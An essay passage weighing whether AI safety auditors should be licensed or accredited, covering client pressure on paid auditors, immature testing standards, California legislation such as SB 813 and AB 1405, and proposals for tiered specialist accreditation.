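A company that wants an honest evaluation may struggle to find a competent evaluator. Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell from outside which firms are competent. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that people will always suspect an auditor paid by its client, so someone has to check the auditors. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and both men work for firms that sell this kind of service, but their point about buyers is plausible. METR and SecureBio are well known, but a newcomer has few ways to prove its competence.

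Licensing could also discourage auditors from overlooking a dangerous capability to please a client. An accreditor could inspect their work, and an auditor that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest modelling the accreditor on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

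The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter opposing an earlier version of California's register, argues that AI auditing lacks agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. The alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants international bodies to write the standards. Until then, it prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can do themselves, but this would leave nobody to check an in-house team that stopped testing too soon.

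The field's immaturity is still a serious problem for licensing, because an accreditor has to approve some method. In spring 2024 a reasonable accreditor might have approved Meta's hacking tests, which were new, public and the work of a well-resourced team. A licensed auditor who followed them exactly would have badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo, as Glazunov and Brand soon showed. Fathom's answer is that standards should be minimums that evaluators are free to exceed, but an auditor paid a fixed fee has little reason to exceed them.

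Updating the standards often would help. An earlier draft of SB 813 called for a review at least once a year. The committee changed this to "regularly" so that the people responsible wouldn't have to review them constantly, and the enacted law kept that word.

Accreditation could also favour auditors who lack the right expertise. Four trade associations told California's legislature that auditors should be certified professionals bound by common standards, a description that fits accountants better than hackers or virologists. AB 1405 already treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its reporting and independence rules. Accountants know how to weigh evidence and resist pressure from clients, and AI auditing needs both skills. But few could recognise that a model's advice would rescue a failed virus culture. If buyers started to choose auditors by whether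 they held an accounting licence, SecureBio might lose work to accounting firms that would then have to hire its staff for their expertise.

The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would have tiers and endorsements for specialities, so SecureBio could qualify in biology without showing that it can audit a company's security. They also suggest that small groups form consortia to cover more areas. An accreditor could base each endorsement on a blind test with prepared models, like AISI's, instead of on degrees or years of experience. That would be expensive, because applicants would soon learn to recognise old models and someone would have to build new ones for every round.

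A licensing scheme would do less damage if it applied only to legally required audits and let everyone else test public models and publish what they find. California's register seems to work roughly this way. Under such a scheme, the Project Zero and XBOW teams wouldn't have needed a licence to show that others had underestimated a model.
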